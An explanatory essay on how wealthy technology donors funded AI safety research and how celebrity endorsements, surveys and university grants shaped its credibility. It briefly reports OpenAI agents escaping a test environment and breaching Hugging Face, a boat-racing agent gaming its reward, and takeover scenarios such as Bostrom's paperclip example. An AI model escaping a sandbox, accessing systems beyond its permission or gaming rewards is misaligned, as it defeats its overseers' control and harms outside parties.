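# How wealthy technology patrons shaped the credibility and agenda of AI safety research

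## The donors and the sums, 2000 to 2026

AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, above all from systems that escape human control or that people misuse with catastrophic results. Mathematicians, machine-learning engineers, philosophers and policy analysts do this research, and for most of its history a few people who made fortunes in technology have paid for it. That history begins in 2000, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI still ran on about $1 million a year in 2015, but by 2026 the field's largest funder was on course to commit more than $1 billion in twelve months.

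A patron is a rich individual or family whose money or public backing sustains a field of research. Patrons mostly leave the choice of projects to a grantmaker, an organisation or person who decides where the money goes. Some of the money pays for research directly, and a good deal goes to field-building, which is spending meant to create a research field through training, fellowships, conferences and new institutes.

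Many AI safety donors and grantmakers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Some also accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. This view gives them a strong reason to spend on reducing existential risks (risks of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), even when such outcomes seem unlikely.

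AI ethics, a neighbouring field, studies present harms of AI such as bias, surveillance and concentrated power. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, note that the AI ethics and AI safety communities share several concerns, including privacy, deception and independent auditing. AI safety focuses more on technical work and on catastrophic risks, which some critics regard as speculative.

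AI safety research began with a worry about AI systems' goals. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) illustrates this worry with an example from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers program an AI system, far more capable than they are, to make as many paperclips as possible in a factory. It converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. The system understands its makers perfectly well, but it pursues with great intensity the goal they programmed, which was slightly wrong.

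Much of the present work is closer to engineering. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI company's models or investigate its incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the incident with two researchers from the evaluator METR. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Redwood relies on philanthropic money, including one grant of $36.6 million.

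### Why the work fell to private donors

Public science agencies generally award money on the advice of established researchers, and before 2015 few established computer scientists had taken up AI safety. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had followed the debate for several years and wanted to know why. It contacted senior computer scientists and looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks. It found little engagement, and thought the objections it did find were largely unconvincing.

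The early institutes also looked unlike ordinary candidates for a research grant. MIRI's work drew more on formal logic, mathematics and philosophy than on machine learning, and, as Campos and Schiff point out, only a minority of its people had a background in technical AI research. The same was true of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom opened at Oxford in 2005. Even with different staff, the institutes would have had little to observe and no quick way to learn whether their methods worked, because some of the harms in question would appear only in the future, if at all.

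Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, offered a more political explanation in his interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He argued that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical case but no majority of voters and no paying market behind them. His organisation took up AI safety when it "seemed a lot weirder", because it reasoned that a small chance of an enormous outcome deserved attention. Berger added that government moves more slowly than donors can.

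That last point fits the first twenty years better than the last three, since the British and American governments both set up AI safety institutes in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. The earlier lack of public money also helps explain why these particular donors got involved, because they were looking for neglected problems. GiveWell, for example, began looking at the risk partly because other philanthropists seemed to be ignoring it.

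### The patrons

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, was the first of these donors. Campos and Schiff describe him as MIRI's lead donor. MIRI originally aimed to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but turned in 2005 to its dangers. It became best known for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised rational agents. MIRI still spent only about $1 million a year in 2015, so it cannot have received very much from anyone. Thiel was important because he gave early.

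Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, has kept giving for longer. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019 and directs most of its grants to work on existential risk from AI. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of grants and events that runs to June 2026, lists $144 million under the fund's name. In 2025 the fund gave about $35 million in 89 grants. Tallinn is also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that planned to give out about $20 million in 2026.

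Elon Musk, whose wealth comes from PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that distributed the money through a grant competition. His gift was about five times the combined yearly budgets of MIRI and FHI. When OpenAI launched later that year, it announced a joint pledge of $1 billion from a group of backers that included Musk and Thiel. The total does not show how much Musk himself gave, though people sometimes credit him with all of it.

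Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have given far more than any of these. They set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, and its partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has given away about $7 billion, mostly from the couple's fortune and mostly for purposes other than AI, such as global health and farm animal welfare. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts its spending on technical AI safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016, $43.2 million in 2017 and $81.7 million in 2021. The 2017 figure includes a single grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

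Later figures come from the grantmaker itself. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

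Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. Between February and August 2022 the fund made $18.7 million in named AI safety grants, and perhaps $32 million in all, before FTX collapsed that November. He is more prominent in the field's history than those sums would suggest. Cryptocurrency money has also come from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum.

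Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy donate through Schmidt Sciences, which mainly supports academic researchers. In 2025 it awarded 27 AI safety grants totalling $10 million. Most of its AI programme has other aims, including faster progress in AI.

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, with no family behind it, so the word patron does not quite fit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the holding at the end of 2025 into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The total is more than twenty times what Coefficient Giving has ever given away. The foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it, Fortune (2026) reported, to community non-profits working on AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity.

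The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since sped up. It announced that it would invest at least $1 billion over a year in four areas: curing diseases, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience. AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. It is hard to tell from the categories how much of this will reach AI safety in the strict sense.

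Anthropic's founders belong on the list mostly for money they have pledged in shares but not yet given. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. A 10% annual payout would be about $37 billion in new giving a year across all causes. Smith says the two main channels will probably be Coefficient Giving, which Anthropic's executives favour, and the OpenAI Foundation. The estimate depended on stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning when the interview appeared in September.

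### Rival counts of the total

There is no official register of AI safety funding, and private estimates of the total differ by a factor of nearly four. The best-known counts come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of the field, who maps the organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI. Fortune (2025) reported that she traced much of these organisations' money to a small group of donors connected with effective altruism, naming Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and put the donors' combined giving at more than $1 billion. Her October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving.

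A third source, *AI safety funder bulletin*, is a mid-2026 digest for people who seek or give grants. It estimates what each of eleven grantmakers gave in 2025 and will probably give in 2026.

| Count | Sum | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| *A genealogy of AI safety* | $763.6 million, 2005 to June 2026 | Individual grants, private and public; no pledges, donors' yearly totals or venture capital |
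| Weiss-Blatt, 2025 | Over $1 billion | Giving by a small circle of donors on existential risk from AI |
| Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | $2.879 billion | A wider map that includes projections and transfers |
| *AI safety funder bulletin* | About $550 million for 2025; about $1.8 billion for 2026 | Best guesses for eleven grantmakers, added together |
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million (2024), $351 million (2025), over $1 billion (2026) | Its own commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |

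Part of the disagreement comes from what is counted. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives two figures for Open Philanthropy, $176.8 million and about $304.5 million. The lower figure is the sum of the individual grants that the compiler could find and record. The higher figure is the sum of yearly totals, which include money that no single entry in the dataset captures. The two figures overlap, so they should not be added together.

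The yearly totals in that dataset stop at 2024, just before the steepest growth. Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million, nearly three times the sum of all the individual Open Philanthropy grants in the dataset. For 2024 alone, the dataset has about $28 million for technical safety, while Coefficient Giving reports $168 million. The larger figure also covers security and field-building, which must account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

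Projections and transfers inflate a total. A projection counts money that a funder has yet to give. A transfer can be counted twice, once when a large grantmaker pays a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes the money on. *AI safety funder bulletin* warns of this double counting because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants.

Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion is therefore too high as a record of money spent, though more plausible as an estimate of money spent and promised. She attributes 71% of it, about $2.0 billion, to Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker's own figures for 2024 to 2026 total a little over $1.5 billion, and the dataset lists roughly $275 million for earlier years. The combined total of about $1.8 billion leaves out some AI policy grants. Most of the difference between her count and the dataset's $763.6 million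 comes from money the grantmaker committed in 2025 and 2026.

Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and TNW reports that about half will go to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves roughly $1 billion for everything else, including biosecurity and animal welfare. The more than $1 billion committed to AI safety fits within that amount only if some of it is paid in later years, and several of the large grants do run for two or three years. A new grant of more than $70 million to Redwood covers two years, and one of $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, covers three.

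The totals above measure, with varying accuracy, only the AI safety work funded by gifts and public grants. The dataset keeps $268.5 million of venture capital in safety and security start-ups separate from its grants because investors expect a return. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on safety research by their own staff.

### How concentrated the money is

The yearly estimates are more useful than the running totals for understanding the field today. These are the six largest grantmakers in *AI safety funder bulletin*, with the basis for each forecast.

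| Grantmaker | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | A post by one of its staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess from $130 million granted so far and its wider plans |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
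| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its announced range of $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A guess; it had not published the total of its latest round |

The 2025 column is more reliable, but it is also incomplete. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving covers two of its funds and excludes any grants it keeps private. It is higher than the grantmaker's own figure of $351 million because the two figures cover different sets of grants.

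By these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70% of the private money in 2025. Weiss-Blatt's map shows almost exactly the same share, which is reassuring because people with few shared sympathies made the two counts in different ways. Coefficient Giving is expected to more than double its grants in 2026, but its share would fall to about 56% because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to increase their giving faster. Together the three would supply about 90% of the total.

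A grantmaker's share of the funding can include money from several patrons. Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises a number of wealthy donors and moves most of its money through recommendations to them. Coefficient Giving has been trying to depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money it directed from sources other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. The couple nonetheless remain its main source of funds, and it is hard to produce a plausible estimate for 2025 in which they paid for less than half of the field's philanthropic budget.

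Of the large funders, only the OpenAI Foundation is new, and its money comes from the company that made ChatGPT. Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic (a Swiss non-profit) and Tallinn's fund were all active by 2019, three years before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation.

Public money has reduced this concentration, though how much again depends on the count. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists eight public bodies totalling about $339 million, or 44% of all the grants it records. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, at about $159 million. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, follows with $74 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. Canada's institute has $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation $20 million and Australia's institute $19.7 million. American and European bodies make up the rest.

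Coefficient Giving's later figures contradict the compiler's conclusion from these entries that government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023. The conclusion was reasonable given the data available, but Coefficient Giving committed more in August 2026 than the dataset records for all eight public bodies across all years. If its commitments for 2024 to 2026 were the only private money counted, the $339 million in public funding would be about 18% of the total, down from 44%.

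The public figure may well be too low. For the UK institute, it includes only the government's initial £100 million and a later grant programme, the Alignment Project, and excludes any other running costs. Doubling the whole public sum to allow for such omissions would raise its share to about 31% of a total that still leaves out the other private donors. Public money was close to nothing before 2023 and is now a substantial minority of the total.

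A government institute spends much of its budget on its own staff and tests. This gives researchers an alternative to working for a donor-backed non-profit, but does less to help independent laboratories that need grants. Berger told Smith that the government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He has an interest in the comparison because he heads the largest private alternative, but he also expects some of the researchers his organisation supports to end up working for regulators.

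## How famous endorsers changed the field's standing

At the start of 2014, MIRI and FHI had small budgets and few allies in computer science. Two years later, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all warned the public about advanced AI, and thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters about its risks. The three men's warnings clearly brought attention and, in Musk's case, money. It is harder to show that they persuaded AI researchers, because a widely read book, a campaign by a leading computer scientist and rapid progress in the technology came in the same years.

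### The warnings of 2014

In the spring of 2014, Hawking and three other scientists published a short article to coincide with the Hollywood film *Transcendence*. In The Independent's version, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they argued that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They wrote that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, and that it was unclear whether anyone could control them in the long run. They complained that hardly anybody was working on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, naming MIRI, FHI, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

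The headline named only Hawking, but his co-authors were the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Tegmark may have been the driving force, since he had already published a similar text. Moss (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, and that Tegmark was also president of the Future of Life Institute. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer and donor, had helped to found both organisations. A patron's institutes had therefore recruited Hawking before newspapers presented him as an independent voice.

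Musk joined in that August by recommending *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's new book on how a machine far more capable than people might escape their control, and telling his Twitter followers that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He went further in October at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that he called AI perhaps the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and compared its developers to the man in a story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will keep the demon in check.

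Reporters were open about covering the remark because of Musk's prominence. The Christian Science Monitor wrote in *Will the machines take over?* that "the world listens" when such a prominent technologist worries, and that people regularly compared Musk to the comic-book hero Iron Man. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 Gates told Reddit users that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. He also recommended Bostrom's book on its cover.

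### The backlash

Because the coverage focused on the speakers, critics could respond by questioning their credentials. Hawking was a physicist, and neither Musk nor Gates had done AI research. *Popular Science* ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better", and other outlets quoted the same few researchers to rebut them.

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might become real one day, but that nobody could usefully work on it yet. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, was more concerned about hype. He had written in 2013 that hype had "killed" AI four times in five decades, because funders cut research budgets when the field failed to meet inflated expectations. LeCun thought an AI uprising was very unlikely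 and very distant, but he accepted that people should think about it and draw up guidelines, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering became common.

LeCun also put his case to Musk in person. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a dinner on 19 November 2014 at which Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and several colleagues tried and failed to change Musk's mind. A few weeks later, Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

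Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called Musk "irresponsible" and "disingenuous" for investing heavily in AI while using religious imagery to attack it. He was speaking to Carmichael in an interview in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*. Etzioni feared that talk of demons and the *Terminator* films would distract the public from the effects of AI on jobs and privacy. He was much kinder about Bostrom, whose research centre he admired, and he thought malevolent AI was a reasonable subject for people who plan 50 or 100 years ahead.

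Etzioni then asked leading AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% said never or in more than 25 years. He took this as evidence against Musk, but the survey didn't ask whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had obtained a fairly similar answer from experts in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent expected human-level AI between about 2040 and 2050, and superintelligence within 30 years after that. Bostrom's concern didn't rely on an early date, since he thought the safety problem might take decades to solve.

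Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, raised a different objection in a 2017 essay on AI policy. He doubted that AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future, and he argued that too much attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from immediate harms and discourage research into them. If he was right, famous endorsers did damage by drawing attention away from those harms.

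The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for technological innovation, gives an annual Luddite Award for hostility to technology. Its ten nominees for 2015 included "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" and states that restricted number-plate readers. The AI entry won a month-long public vote with 27%. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites themselves, but argued that their warnings would frighten the public and policymakers and make them less willing to support AI research. The vote is poor evidence of what AI researchers believed, since the voters were people who follow a think tank's contest, but Atkinson's statement is a clear case of a critic judging the field by its two most famous supporters.

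Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied for the Future of Life Institute three days after the nominations, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed at least one of two open letters that year, one supporting beneficial AI and the other opposing offensive autonomous weapons. They noted that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of modern computing and control theory, had also thought superhuman machines could be a problem. They wrote that the aim was to keep AI research going by keeping it beneficial, not to slow it down.

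Their best argument was that investment in AI had reached record levels during two years of public debate, although Atkinson had predicted that alarm would make AI research lose its funding. OpenAI had also just launched with pledges of $1 billion. Their defence of Musk was weaker. They observed that he had landed a rocket only days earlier, but that fine piece of engineering didn't qualify him in AI, and critics had already been complaining about people using their standing in one field to claim authority in another.

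Bostrom, who had gained more than most from Musk's support, also saw a drawback to it. He told Carmichael that somebody had to identify the issue so that money and talent would go into it. But he said further alarm was counterproductive, because the field needed to avoid alienating the AI researchers who would eventually have to put any safety techniques into practice.

### The demand for expert believers

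Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, observed in May 2015 that people's objection to taking AI risk seriously had changed. When he became interested in the subject in about 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Gates, Musk and hundreds of academics and investors said they believed in it, people objected instead that no real experts in AI agreed with them.

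Alexander therefore drew up a list of prominent AI researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI or its early arrival. He named ten living researchers, including Russell, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (a method that trains systems by reward). He added Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who had described in the 1960s how an intelligent machine might design a still better one. The Future of Life Institute took up the list within days. Krakovna (2015) introduced it in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* as an answer to media that "relentlessly" focused on the concerns of public figures.

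Several people on the list had spoken long before Hawking or Musk, so the celebrities cannot have persuaded them. Legg had discussed the dangers in his doctoral dissertation, and the roboticist Andrew Davison had taken the possibility of superhuman AI seriously since 2006. But the celebrities did give Alexander, and later journalists, a reason to look for these researchers.

Not everyone on the list had expressed alarm, though. It includes Hans Moravec, who expected robots to surpass humanity and welcomed them as its heirs, and researchers who had said only that the question deserved study. Staff of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute helped Alexander compile the list. It left out Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who with LeCun were the best-known pioneers of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that was then transforming AI.

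Alexander did not think the two sides were far apart. The sceptics he read wanted a few bright people to do preliminary work and nobody to panic or ban AI research, and the leaders of the AI risk movement wanted the same. He thought they really disagreed about how soon to prepare, and above all about whether AI might improve too abruptly for anyone to react. The surviving record supports him on the importance of timing. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015), published that August, collected answers that Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, and others had given to named critics. Muehlhauser listed nine of his own replies and noted timelines as a point at issue in six.

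### The open letter and Musk's cheque

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on beneficial AI, which called for research to ensure that AI systems are robust and do what people want. Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Musk donated $10 million within days. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. By this account, Musk was following specialists who had already endorsed the field.

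Musk had been issuing warnings since August, so the letter cannot explain his beliefs, even though it came before his gift. The letter also grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico that he attended, and he signed it himself, so he may well have decided on the gift before the signatures became public. After the letter, he could answer the charge of amateurism by presenting himself as backing the experts.

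The letter's mildness helped. It contained no mention of extinction or request to slow down, and Carmichael counts both Bostrom and Etzioni among those who signed. The signatures are good evidence that many researchers would support safety research in early 2015, but not that they shared Musk's fears, and Etzioni plainly did not.

If Musk did not create this support, other causes must explain it. One is Bostrom's book, which Metz thought had an outsized effect on the discussion. The book's effect is hard to separate from that of the endorsements, because it shaped what Musk said and his recommendation brought it readers. Russell's influence is easier to separate. He raised the issue on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, the year before he wrote the article with Hawking, and later lobbied his colleagues. He reported that senior researchers who had never shown concern in public were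 privately coming to think they should take the matter very seriously.

Russell's report suggests a more modest role for the famous endorsers. If some researchers were already worried but feared ridicule, famous allies could have made it safer for them to speak. Allan Dafoe, who worked at FHI, told Metz in 2018 that people could now discuss the risks of AI without seeming "lost in science fiction". Dafoe had an interest in saying so. In the same article, Etzioni still called the worry "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

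Progress in AI also gave researchers a reason to reconsider the field, independent of celebrity endorsements. In January 2016 DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, which many leading researchers had thought was a decade away. Two weeks earlier, LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. OpenAI later trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game, and it did so by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. This was a small, working example of the problem that Bostrom had illustrated with paperclips. Metz suggests that Facebook's privacy and misinformation scandals also contributed by making people readier to think about unintended consequences.

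David Krueger, who was entering deep learning research at the time and later became a prominent AI safety advocate, recalls that the endorsements settled little. He had expected Russell's support to end the claim that no serious people were worried, but his colleagues dismissed Russell as a figure from "good old-fashioned AI", the tradition that machine learning was displacing. The younger researchers did respect Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, but all three played the risk down, although Bengio soon came to think that a few people should study it.

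Krueger dates a change of tone to 2016. That year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, described accidents in the ordinary language of machine learning, and a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on the subject. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he wanted to stop AI from killing everyone, they said it sounded cool and went on to describe their own work. He found that people openly mocked the idea less often but had not become curious about it. By his account, large language models did far more to convince the profession, because they made the problems practical. Krueger is a campaigner and wrote from memory about ten years later, but his account agrees well with the surveys.

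### When the experts became the endorsers

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio began issuing warnings that year. Both said the speed of recent progress had changed their minds. Hawking and Musk had failed to persuade them for most of a decade, but they changed position within months of ChatGPT's release. This is strong evidence that AI's capabilities mattered more to them than who was worried about AI.

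At the end of that May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were listed first, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gates signed too, but further down. The organisers in 2023 did not need to lead with a famous name from outside the field, as a newspaper had in 2014 when it put the physicist in its headline and the AI expert in the small print.

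Patrons still mattered, though less visibly. A donor's money helped sustain the organisation that collected the signatures, while scientists supplied the authority. Critics could hardly claim that Hinton did not understand neural networks, so they questioned motives instead, and some argued that AI companies talked about extinction to make their products seem powerful. LeCun did not sign and continued to reject the extinction risk argument on technical grounds.

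By 2026, many endorsers were people building AI systems. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

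The same week, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 24.1 million views when it appeared two days later in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). By then, three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic were enough to command attention, even for someone without a fortune or a Nobel Prize.

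### Surveys of AI researchers

The best evidence on whether AI researchers changed their minds comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The group says in its *FAQ* that it has kept its questions almost identical between rounds, so the answers can show a trend.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Median chance that AI's long-run effect is "extremely bad" (for example, extinction) | Share who want society to give safety research more priority |
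|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% |

The typical estimate of the danger did not change in seven years, but support for work on it rose by about twenty percentage points, mostly early in that period. A separate survey of machine-learning researchers in 2019 already found a strong majority in favour of giving AI safety research priority. AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey in August, three months before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT cannot explain the increase. Earlier progress in deep learning could explain it, as could the growth of safety research as a respectable specialism. The endorsements are a less plausible explanation, since the most prominent ones came before the 2016 survey and support kept rising after it. The surveys also count interpretability and public policy as safety research, so a researcher could favour more of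 it without being concerned about extinction.

No comparable survey exists from before 2014. The nearest is Müller and Bostrom's, whose respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. AI Impacts found lower figures in 2016, with median answers of 10% for "bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". The difference doesn't show that the famous warnings reassured anybody, because Müller and Bostrom had drawn some of their experts from conferences on the theory of AI and on human-level AI, where people were already interested in the subject. But the two surveys give no evidence that the endorsements made researchers more afraid.

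Estimates also vary widely around the median. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% from 1,321 answers, but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

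Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already feared an existential risk. The article also reported that AI Impacts had received funding from sources linked to effective altruism, so some of the field's patrons helped pay to measure its credibility. AI Impacts accepts that answers shift with the framing of a question, so it uses several framings in every round and points out the differences when it reports the results. In 2023 it also looked up demographic details of many people who had not responded, to check how representative its sample was.

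Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 AI Impacts survey responded, so worried researchers may be over-represented. Self-selection can matter a great deal. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. This is a good reason to distrust the exact level of concern in the AI Impacts surveys, but less of a reason to distrust the trend, unless worried researchers became much more likely to respond after 2016.

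Researchers at University College London avoided leading questions by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most. Existential risk was not the main answer, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Around four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). The team complained that a few powerful, loud voices were drowning out the range of opinion among researchers. Etzioni had made much the same complaint about Musk.

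These results are compatible, because a researcher may think extinction unlikely, worry more about misinformation, and still want somebody to study the worst case. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 78% of the experts he surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. This argument is central to Bostrom's book, which Musk and Gates had recommended to the public. Field had 111 respondents and a response rate of about 10%, so the percentages are rough, but the large gap between them shows that the concern had spread much further than the book's reasoning.

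The newest survey suggests that opinion has since hardened. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The London team had asked a different question, so the two results cannot be compared to measure any change. Still, favouring a slowdown or halt is far from the position of 2015, when Russell and Tegmark defended their movement by insisting that it did not want to slow AI research at all.

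## How donor money brought AI safety into universities

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute used $10 million from Elon Musk to open a competition for AI safety research grants, and hundreds of academics applied. Accepting a grant meant committing students and working time to the subject, which was far more than signing an open letter required. Over the next four years donors also paid for whole university centres, at sharply rising cost, but they could not make a university keep a centre open.

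### The 2015 competition

CSER (2015), the existential-risk centre at Cambridge, described Musk as one of its own advisers when it announced his gift, and added that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn had paid for the Puerto Rico conference beforehand. The competition for the money, by contrast, followed the practices of public science funding. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) promised confidential peer review of the kind that the major American science agencies use. It offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and centre grants of up to $1.5 million. About half of the first $6 million would go to computer science, and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

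The organisers excluded work that aimed only to make AI more capable. They gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then, but they also accepted work on near-term problems if a solution looked like a first step towards a longer-term one. An established academic could therefore apply without stating any belief about superintelligence. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject. The organisers also wanted projects that public agencies would probably reject as too speculative or too long-term.

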